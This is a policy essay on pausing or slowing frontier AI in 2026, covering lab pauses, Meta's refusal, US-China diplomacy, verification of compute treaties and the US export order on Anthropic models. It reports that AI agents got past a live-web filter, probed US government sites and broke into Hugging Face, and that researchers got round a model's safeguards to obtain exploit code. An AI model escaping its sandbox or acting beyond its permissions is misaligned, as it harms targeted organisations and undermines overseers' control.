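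OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning* on the latest models the company planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI spent the time making its research systems more secure, attacking them to find weaknesses, and monitoring more of what its models did. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other jobs were waiting to move to safer systems. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards.

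OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't put a figure on either. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI won't charge customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Unlike the two lost weeks, this expense will continue for as long as OpenAI monitors in this way.

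Astra's delay was short, and OpenAI's caution in August evidently didn't drive customers away. On September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and set out the safeguards for its release. By September 11 OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra, and demand was so heavy that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported this and that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

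OpenAI's next pause was broader. On September 20, an agent in a training run that was meant to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filter that blocked live sites and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. OpenAI had assumed in its written safety argument that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

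OpenAI announced the wider halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

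OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, although the wider halt may have been shorter because only one run stopped at first. Frontier training resumed without live internet access. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) ("After Anthropic, OpenAI also calls for braking AI"), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's retelling of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI again gave no figure, so outsiders can't tell how much it lost.

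### What Anthropic did

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down, The Next Web reported. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work after the incidents it had reported in July. It had stopped outside testers from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

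Anthropic may not have regarded a pause in part of its training as slowing down, in which case both statements could be true. But the episode shows why labs might not rely on each other's announcements. In August, anyone who believed Anthropic's statement would have thought it was carrying on as normal, and OpenAI slowed down anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that no lab can slow down unless its rivals do.

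Anthropic also gave up some product work. It had been moving about 150 product engineers to security since April, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). By the end of November, it had also disclosed a six-week delay to pretraining its next frontier model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic said no safety incident had caused the delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses, which followed public embarrassments.

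Those embarrassments suggest why a lab might stop alone. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which a developer that ignores safety may suffer a disaster of its own and lose what it has gained. The break-ins were partly a risk of this kind, because a lab whose agents hack another company has to deal with the victim, the press and possibly the courts, while its rivals don't. With share sales ahead, both labs had good selfish reasons to stop and repair their systems, even if everyone else continued. This doesn't show that they would accept a loss to reduce a danger everyone shares.

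### From two weeks to two years

The extra year or two that Amodei wants is far longer than OpenAI's August pause, which lasted two weeks and covered one type of training on some models.

The ground a lab loses by pausing alone may also grow faster than the length of the pause. Suppose a rival's progress doubles in speed every six months because its AI keeps getting better at AI research. Measured at today's speed, the rival gains about two weeks of progress during a two-week pause, so a lab with a lead of a few months would keep most of it. During a one-year pause, the rival gains about 2.2 years. The faster AI speeds up its own development, the more ground a lab would lose in a long pause if it stopped alone, but Amodei thinks that is also when slowing down matters most.

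A lab can also pause for two weeks without disappointing many people, because it can keep selling its existing models while its engineers make urgent repairs. But after a year without a better model, customers might leave, and investors who had paid for data centres would ask why the company wasn't using them to train one.

A long pause is hard for one lab alone because its rivals can pull ahead while it waits. If every lab paused, they would still lose the income they expected from better models, but none would fall behind the others. OpenAI paused largely on its own, which made its pauses harder than a general slowdown, though they were easier in that they were short. They are good evidence that a leading lab can halt its most important training, restart it and stay near the front. They provide little evidence about whether several labs would keep to a slower pace for years, with each of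 them tempted to cheat.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of pauses that each lab decides on for itself when something has gone wrong. At present each lab also decides what to pause and when it is safe to resume.

### Meta refuses

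On October 12, two days after the reports of Cannon-Brookes's remarks, Meta released new models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, that it said could compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). The next day, Forlini argued in Fortune that Meta's success had ended any hope of pacing (2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*).

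Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had again rejected a coordinated slowdown in an interview with the Financial Times. Forlini argued that one company's refusal can undermine a slowdown, so there might effectively be none if Meta didn't take part. She quoted an X user who wrote that "one defection breaks the entire strategy" because the other labs would have to speed up or be overtaken.

Meta looked like a serious competitor. In its own tests, its new models beat GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 in some areas, including coding. Companies usually choose comparisons that flatter them, but the independent testing firm Vals also ranked Muse Wonder first on hacking and security tasks. Meta planned to spend $145 billion on computing equipment and data centres in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. It needed sales to justify that spending, so it had strong reasons not to slow down.

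The stag hunt gives Forlini's argument some support. If a slowdown fails unless all five frontier labs take part, and each decides independently, a lab needs to think each of its four rivals is about 90% likely to slow down to put the chance of all four doing so at two thirds. If even one lab is certain to refuse, the slowdown fails. If Zuckerberg thinks the danger is small, he may think racing is his best choice whatever the others do, in which case reassurance from Amodei or Altman wouldn't change his mind.

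But a slowdown can be partial. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on the most capable firm, and a firm that is behind may race until it catches up while the leader holds back. Meta's progress up to October is compatible with this pattern. Pacing becomes difficult once Meta catches up, because the leaders then can't hold back without letting it pass them.

Efforts to slow down continued after Forlini's article. Amodei proposed a legal speed limit in November, and OpenAI called for common safety standards on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed people's abilities. According to 凤凰网, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough as models passed successive thresholds, so that cautious companies wouldn't be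 at a disadvantage, but the two men didn't explain how anyone would enforce this.

That omission matters because of Meta. In September Altman had told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and had hinted at a pact between the labs. OpenAI also promised that month to start a voluntary effort on safety standards "with or without government support". A voluntary pact could work among labs that would slow down if they trusted each other, but it can't bind a company that would rather race. Slowing that company down would take a penalty, most likely a legal one. Meta's refusal is a good reason to doubt that the labs can arrange a slowdown among themselves, but a law could apply to Meta whether or not Zuckerberg agreed with it.

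### The same obstacle, and two responses

At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei described much the same obstacle as Cannon-Brookes had in October. Each thought his company couldn't slow AI development by itself. The two lab heads concluded that companies and countries should act together, while Cannon-Brookes concluded that Atlassian should carry on.

The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic also kept developing frontier models after Davos. They could wish for a slower world without giving anything up. Transformer described their message as "one of helplessness", but the pauses of the following summer suggest that they were less helpless than they sounded. A lab can delay a training run by several weeks without anyone's permission. When Altman backed pacing in September, he accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides but said that it would be worth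 it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

Still, it makes a difference whether someone asks for coordination. In a prisoner's dilemma the labs need someone to penalise racing, and in a stag hunt they need reasons to trust each other. They are unlikely to get either if everyone who sees the problem treats it as settled. Cannon-Brookes had less to contribute than Hassabis or Amodei, since Atlassian has no frontier training run it could pause in exchange for a rival's restraint. But he seems to have stopped looking for partners because no company can do this alone, which is why partners are needed.

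Cannon-Brookes's own explanation was about rivalry between countries, which is a harder problem than rivalry between companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so a single government could impose the same limit on all of them and punish any that broke it. No government has that power over both the United States and China.

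## Could rival countries agree on a slowdown and check it?

The argument that rivalry between countries rules out a slowdown has three steps. Advanced AI brings economic and military power. A country that slows down alone loses some of that power to its rivals. Nobody could check or enforce a treaty to prevent this. If all three are true, governments will keep their labs going however dangerous they think AI is, and Cannon-Brookes may as well continue his work.

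Few people dispute that it matters who leads in AI. The day after Amodei published his September essay, Donald Trump played down calls to slow AI by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei disagrees with Trump about the pace but agrees about the stakes. He warned in the essay that everyone, not just Americans, would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead. Both assume that the winner would control its AI, but a country that got there first with badly misaligned models would gain much less than Trump expects.

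The argument depends mostly on the third step. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, accepts the first two. He told TechRadar's Benedict Collins that the United States and China both have "enormous incentives to keep moving", and compared the moment to the start of the nuclear arms race. But he added that the consequences of that race eventually became serious enough that the rivals had to start talking about limits.

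### How close are the Chinese models?

In late 2026 China's best models were some months behind the strongest American models on sale, and American labs had better ones that they hadn't released. ABC News described a smaller gap, reporting that Chinese models were often cheaper and by some measures just as capable. Both descriptions can be right, because a model may match its rivals on some benchmarks and still do worse on long, difficult tasks.

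China is further behind in chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending his government's export controls, so he had a reason to make the gap sound large.

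The size of the lead determines how long American labs could slow down alone. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind and keep going at today's speed, while American labs drop to half speed. In a year, the Americans make six months of progress and the Chinese make twelve, which erases the lead. If China ignored a slowdown long enough to gain the year or two that Amodei wants, the United States would probably lose its lead, but it would not lose it in a pause of a few weeks.

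This calculation treats the two countries' progress as independent, which it may not be. In September, US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique. If the agencies are right, Chinese labs get some of their progress from American labs, so they would slow down somewhat if American labs did.

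Amodei wants to keep the American lead by not selling China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. This would give American labs more room to slow down without China's cooperation, but could also make that cooperation harder to get. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States were also restricting China's access to computing power.

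### What did China say?

The phrase "Cold War playbook", which many reports attributed to Beijing, comes from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed tabloid. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), the editorial said the real purpose of Amodei's essay was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". It also argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of the technology.

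The Chinese government's own answer was milder. On September 14, a Reuters journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk. He replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance and served no one's interest, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. He did not mention the Cold War, and he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

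Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify this, and the ministry added a longer answer to the next day's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*. In it, Guo said that AI was developing "at an incredible speed", which made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". He pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published the day before. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

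The ministry agreed that AI could get out of control but objected to a plan that singled out China. The objection has some force. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei admits pacing will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. To China, the plan could look like a request to stay in second place. A defender of Amodei could answer that the United States can also offer to relax export controls, which gives China a reason to negotiate.

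Two weeks before Amodei's essay, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that, as a condition for serious talks, the United States would have to prove its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Officials often use the account to signal their thinking. The condition is less hostile than it sounds, since Amodei also wants outside evaluators in every American frontier lab, and their reports could be part of the proof.

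MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites several earlier signs that China might cooperate, including the declaration on AI risks that it signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the safety institute that some of its leading researchers set up. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Nate Soares works.) These signs are encouraging, but they required little of China. A country that is behind also gains if the leader slows down, so it has a motive to praise restraint whether or not it intends to slow down itself.

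### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards on AI and Trump as resisting curbs. Trump rejected a slowdown in public more plainly than Xi did that month, though the usual worry in the United States is that China would refuse one.

The visit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The US and China did agree to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). Before the dialogue, The Straits Times reported that it would also cover sharing methods for testing models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

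Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition for AI supremacy would not affect this. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

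None of these agreements limits how fast anyone trains models, and Bessent didn't explain how either country would check that a human had made a military decision. Still, the two governments reached them during a chip dispute, so they can agree on some things despite their rivalry. They started with measures that protect both sides and require little sacrifice from either. A limit on training would require much more sacrifice, and each country would want proof that the other was complying.

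### What would a treaty limit?

A treaty needs to limit something countable, because an inspector can't measure "slower progress". Most proposals would limit computing power. The computing used in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each chip can do per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the run's length in seconds.

Suppose a lab uses 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, gets 40% of that speed, and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The run takes about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A treaty could forbid runs above some total, or require a safety test before any run above it. Governments could slow development without stopping it by raising the limit a little each year.

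Drafts of such treaties already exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. MIRI's researchers wrote a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), with commentary explaining each part. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips, and bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

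MIRI asks for much more in its draft than Amodei does, since the draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. MIRI's researchers describe many of the draft's numbers as best guesses that need further study. They point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't contain all its details either. Each country worked out its inspection arrangements separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A government could therefore agree to a limit in principle before experts had settled exactly where to set it.

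A limit on computing is also only a stand-in for a limit on danger, because a smaller model can still be misaligned. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect proof that a lab had stayed under a given number of operations wouldn't show that the rule had made anyone safer.

### How could inspectors check it?

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation RAND, interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to check training that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that labs were using their known chips as they said, and that nobody was using chips they hadn't declared.

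| Method | What it detects | What it misses | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting advanced chips | Large numbers of chips going missing on the way to data centres | Chips sold before the count began, smuggled chips, secret factories | Sellers keep records, but there is no international register |
| Monitoring data centres | Large unreported sites, and chips entering or leaving known ones | What the chips are computing | The equipment exists, but joint monitoring doesn't |
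| Checking computations | Training runs that differ from what a lab declared | Work on chips the inspectors don't know about | In part, but not in a form that would stop a determined cheat |
| Inspections and interviews | Undeclared equipment, and staff whose accounts conflict | Places inspectors can't enter, and people who lie well | Arms inspectors do this, but not yet for AI |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff | Governments could set it up quickly |

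Counting chips is possible because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. A register could record each chip leaving the factory, and inspectors could visit data centres to check that the chips were where their owners said. This gets harder as China makes more of its own chips. A register based on Nvidia's sales would contain little information about Chinese chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. Export controls may be making the problem worse by giving China another reason to produce its own chips.

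Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, which exceeds the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. At known sites, inspectors could watch the gates and install their own cameras to make sure nobody added, removed or altered chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of the gates as highly feasible within two years. As a precedent, it cites the START nuclear treaty, under which American inspectors watched the gates of a Russian missile factory for years.

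Checking what the chips compute is the most difficult part. Baker and colleagues describe three technical approaches:

- **Security features in the chips.** The chips keep a record of what they do, which inspectors can analyse without seeing the underlying data. This would give the clearest view, but each country would have to trust chips that its rival might have tampered with, and owners might have to replace insecure ones.
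- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the lab declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware.
- **Power meters and repeat runs.** The lab hands over records of its training, and inspectors repeat parts of it on computers they trust to see whether they get the same result. Meters show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used.

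To illustrate the last one, suppose a lab's declared runs would have used 60% of the electricity that the meters recorded. The lab would then have to explain the other 40%. It might have a good explanation, such as serving customers, which inspectors could also check. But a lab could design fake code and data that pass the test, and researchers haven't yet found reliable ways to detect them.

Checks on people need much less preparation. Inspectors could interview engineers separately and compare their answers. Governments could offer rewards and asylum to anyone who reported a violation through a confidential channel. If a secret project needs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 39%. Baker and colleagues say more generally that whistleblowing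 depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

They count six layers in all, including spying by intelligence agencies, which would continue whatever a treaty said. If each layer had only a 40% chance of catching a violation and worked independently, a violator would escape all six less than 5% of the time. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, because a state that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a violation can also coach them for interviews.

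Baker and colleagues concluded that countries could eventually become confident in this kind of verification, and found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they expected that a determined state could evade the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress. An agreement could therefore be checked in principle, but hardly with the equipment available at the time of writing. In their July statement, lab employees asked governments to help close this gap.

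### How might a country cheat?

**Hidden data centres.** A state could build a data centre underground or spread its chips over many ordinary buildings. It would have to work on a small scale to avoid notice, which would slow it down. With 1,000 hidden chips, the 100-day run described above would take 1,000 days. A state might also refuse to let inspectors into a suspicious building, but Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat the refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear inspectors already tend to do. Hiding chips is therefore a serious problem mainly for a treaty that has to catch small projects or that lasts long enough for one to finish.

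**More efficient training** is the more serious problem because it makes the limit outdated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of capability each year, a lab will need only an eighth as much after three years. A run that once took 10,000 chips would then take 1,250, which are much easier to hide. Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but they would then have to inspect more and more ordinary computing.

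MIRI's researchers would ban the research that leads to such improvements. That is logical, but research is harder to inspect than a data centre. A few people can test a new training method on a small number of chips and carry the result away in their heads. If AI systems can do the research, fewer people need to know about it, so fewer can report it. A limit on computing is therefore better at delaying AI development by a few years than at stopping it for good. This is a bigger problem for MIRI's plan than for Amodei's, because a few years is roughly what Amodei wants.

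Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. A country could keep fine-tuning it and using it to help with AI research. A treaty could count further training towards the limit, but couldn't take away what the model can already do. So an agreement would have to aim to prevent models more dangerous than those already in circulation. The longer governments wait, the more capable those models will be, because developers keep releasing new ones.

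A frontier model's parameters are extremely valuable and can be stolen by copying them, so neither country will want its rival's inspectors near them. A monitoring device might also be used for spying. Most of the technical work tries to solve this problem. In the designs of Baker and colleagues, equipment that both sides have examined would analyse the data on the spot and report only whether the lab had kept the rules, so inspectors would never see the model. The designs cover only the largest clusters of chips, so most companies' computers would not be monitored. A government could reasonably refuse to install such equipment until engineers make it secure. If they can, the risk of theft becomes a much weaker objection.

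Even if one side caught the other cheating, no court could fine China or the United States as a competition authority can fine a company. The main penalty would be the other side ending its own slowdown, perhaps along with sanctions or a ban on selling chips. As with the labs, this threat is weak against a country that could quickly gain a permanent lead by cheating, so an agreement is likely to be easier to enforce while AI development still depends heavily on people.

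### Have rivals held back before?

One expert told CNA that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties (*Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). Those treaties are a good starting point because the countries that signed them distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban all tests but couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans asked for seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. So they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes, and banned the tests each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

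The countries that signed the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests kept to it because radioactive fallout had made these tests unpopular, cheating was easy to detect, and both superpowers could go on developing weapons underground. Allowing underground tests was also the treaty's main weakness, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China, which hadn't signed, continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

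An AI treaty could copy this approach by limiting only the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect. It might then have the same weakness, because labs would put their effort into better methods and smaller runs. Detection would also be harder, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, while a training run looks from outside much like any other work in a data centre.

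A later treaty, which bans all nuclear tests and opened for signature in 1996, is more encouraging. It has never come into force because several countries, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Its organisation still built a worldwide monitoring network, which detected all six of the tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Governments can therefore fund a verification system before they agree on how to use it.

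The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union helped draft it and secretly broke it from the start. Its biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments got their first detailed account of the programme only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

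This history is a reason to worry about relying mainly on whistleblowers. Thousands of people knew something about the programme, but for well over a decade nobody gave the outside world a full account. The Soviet state could punish its scientists and stop them travelling, and it told many of them that the Americans were cheating too. China could do much the same with its engineers, and an American government might put heavy pressure on its own.

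Countries later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly because inspectors might learn the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against biological attack. AI labs would raise the same objection. But AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips that only a few factories make, whereas a laboratory can grow dangerous bacteria in equipment that could also be used to make vaccines.

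In the best-known example of scientists holding back, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere in July 1974 to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with rules that matched the precautions to the risk of each experiment.

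The moratorium lasted less than a year, and everyone knew from the start that a meeting would review it. It covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field where most people knew each other and depended on public grants, so anyone who ignored it would have risked their reputation and funding. It had no inspectors and didn't bind the secret Soviet programme, which went on to use the new genetic methods to make more dangerous germs.

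Asilomar is a better model for the short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic than for an agreement between governments. Frontier labs could copy its fixed review date and graded precautions, which would answer part of Hahn's complaint that a pause needs conditions for ending. The biologists' freedom from commercial pressure would be harder to copy. In 1974 no industry sold the products of gene splicing, and Berg's colleagues had no investors expecting a return, as the labs now do on their data centres.

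## What have governments done to slow or control AI?

In June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, and within hours Anthropic had withdrawn both from all customers worldwide. This is evidence against the widest reading of Cannon-Brookes's remark, that AI is out of governments' hands too. On that reading, a treaty would be useless even with perfect inspections, because the countries that signed it couldn't restrain their own labs.

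### The order of June 12

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had gotten the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

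The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company switched both models off for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

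The department had used an *is-informed letter*, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department had regularly sent such letters to American firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, which is how the order could apply to Anthropic's own staff.

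According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One was a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the department was stretching both. The department had previously controlled a model's parameters but never the model itself, and had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. Nobody had used a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to restrict foreigners from every country before.

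An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). The legal doubts didn't help Anthropic in June, because it had to comply with the order before it could contest it.

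### Access ended, but training didn't have to

The order restricted who could use two finished models but didn't forbid Anthropic from training their successors. An American company that trains a model in the United States with American staff isn't exporting anything. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best product, but it could keep working on the next one during that time.

The order may have slowed Anthropic's research a little, because its researchers rely heavily on Claude. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both new models, and a second letter on June 26 restored their access only to Mythos 5. Mayer Brown also warned that on a broad reading of the order, a lab might need a licence whenever foreign staff develop or maintain its AI systems. Frontier labs employ many foreign researchers, so a government that insisted on this reading could seriously disrupt training. This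 would be a clumsy way to slow AI, because it would exclude people by nationality, however dangerous the model was.

The second letter also let some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. By then it had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for their research. The government obtained the technical change and these concessions in under three weeks.

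It is unclear whether the order made anyone safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the finding is right, the government took one product off the market while other models still had the ability that worried officials. It also could not have withdrawn Kimi by sending a letter to an American company. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) objects more broadly that limits on releases threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. That is a disadvantage of acting alone, and a reason to want an agreement that each country can check.

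Anthropic also complained that the same standard, applied to every company, "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". If this is true, the US government could stop the release of American frontier models by enforcing a standard that none of them can meet.

### A request that was hard to refuse

Ten days before the letter, Donald Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" under which labs would show the government their frontier models before release. The order said it didn't authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new one.

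On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that the government had approved all of the roughly 20 partners. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved customers one at a time. But a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

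On July 8, after 12 days, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. OpenAI had complied, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cybersecurity defenders.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by the day GPT-5.6 came out. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

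This secrecy is a problem even for people who want a slowdown, because a lab is more likely to accept a limit if it knows the rule and can see that its rivals face the same one. In an analysis for the Center for American Progress, Conner warns that a president could let one party's national committee use a new model before an election and keep it from the other party's, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, which led some people to suspect that it had singled Anthropic out.

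Limits on release also miss some of the danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, with the usual safeguards off. A government can approve every customer of a model and still have no say in how the lab uses it internally, and any recursive self-improvement would also happen inside the lab.

### The White House accord

By late September, both companies' break-ins were public, and the administration had to respond. On September 29, less than two weeks before the reports of Cannon-Brookes's remarks, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. "Super intelligence" was his administration's new name for AI.

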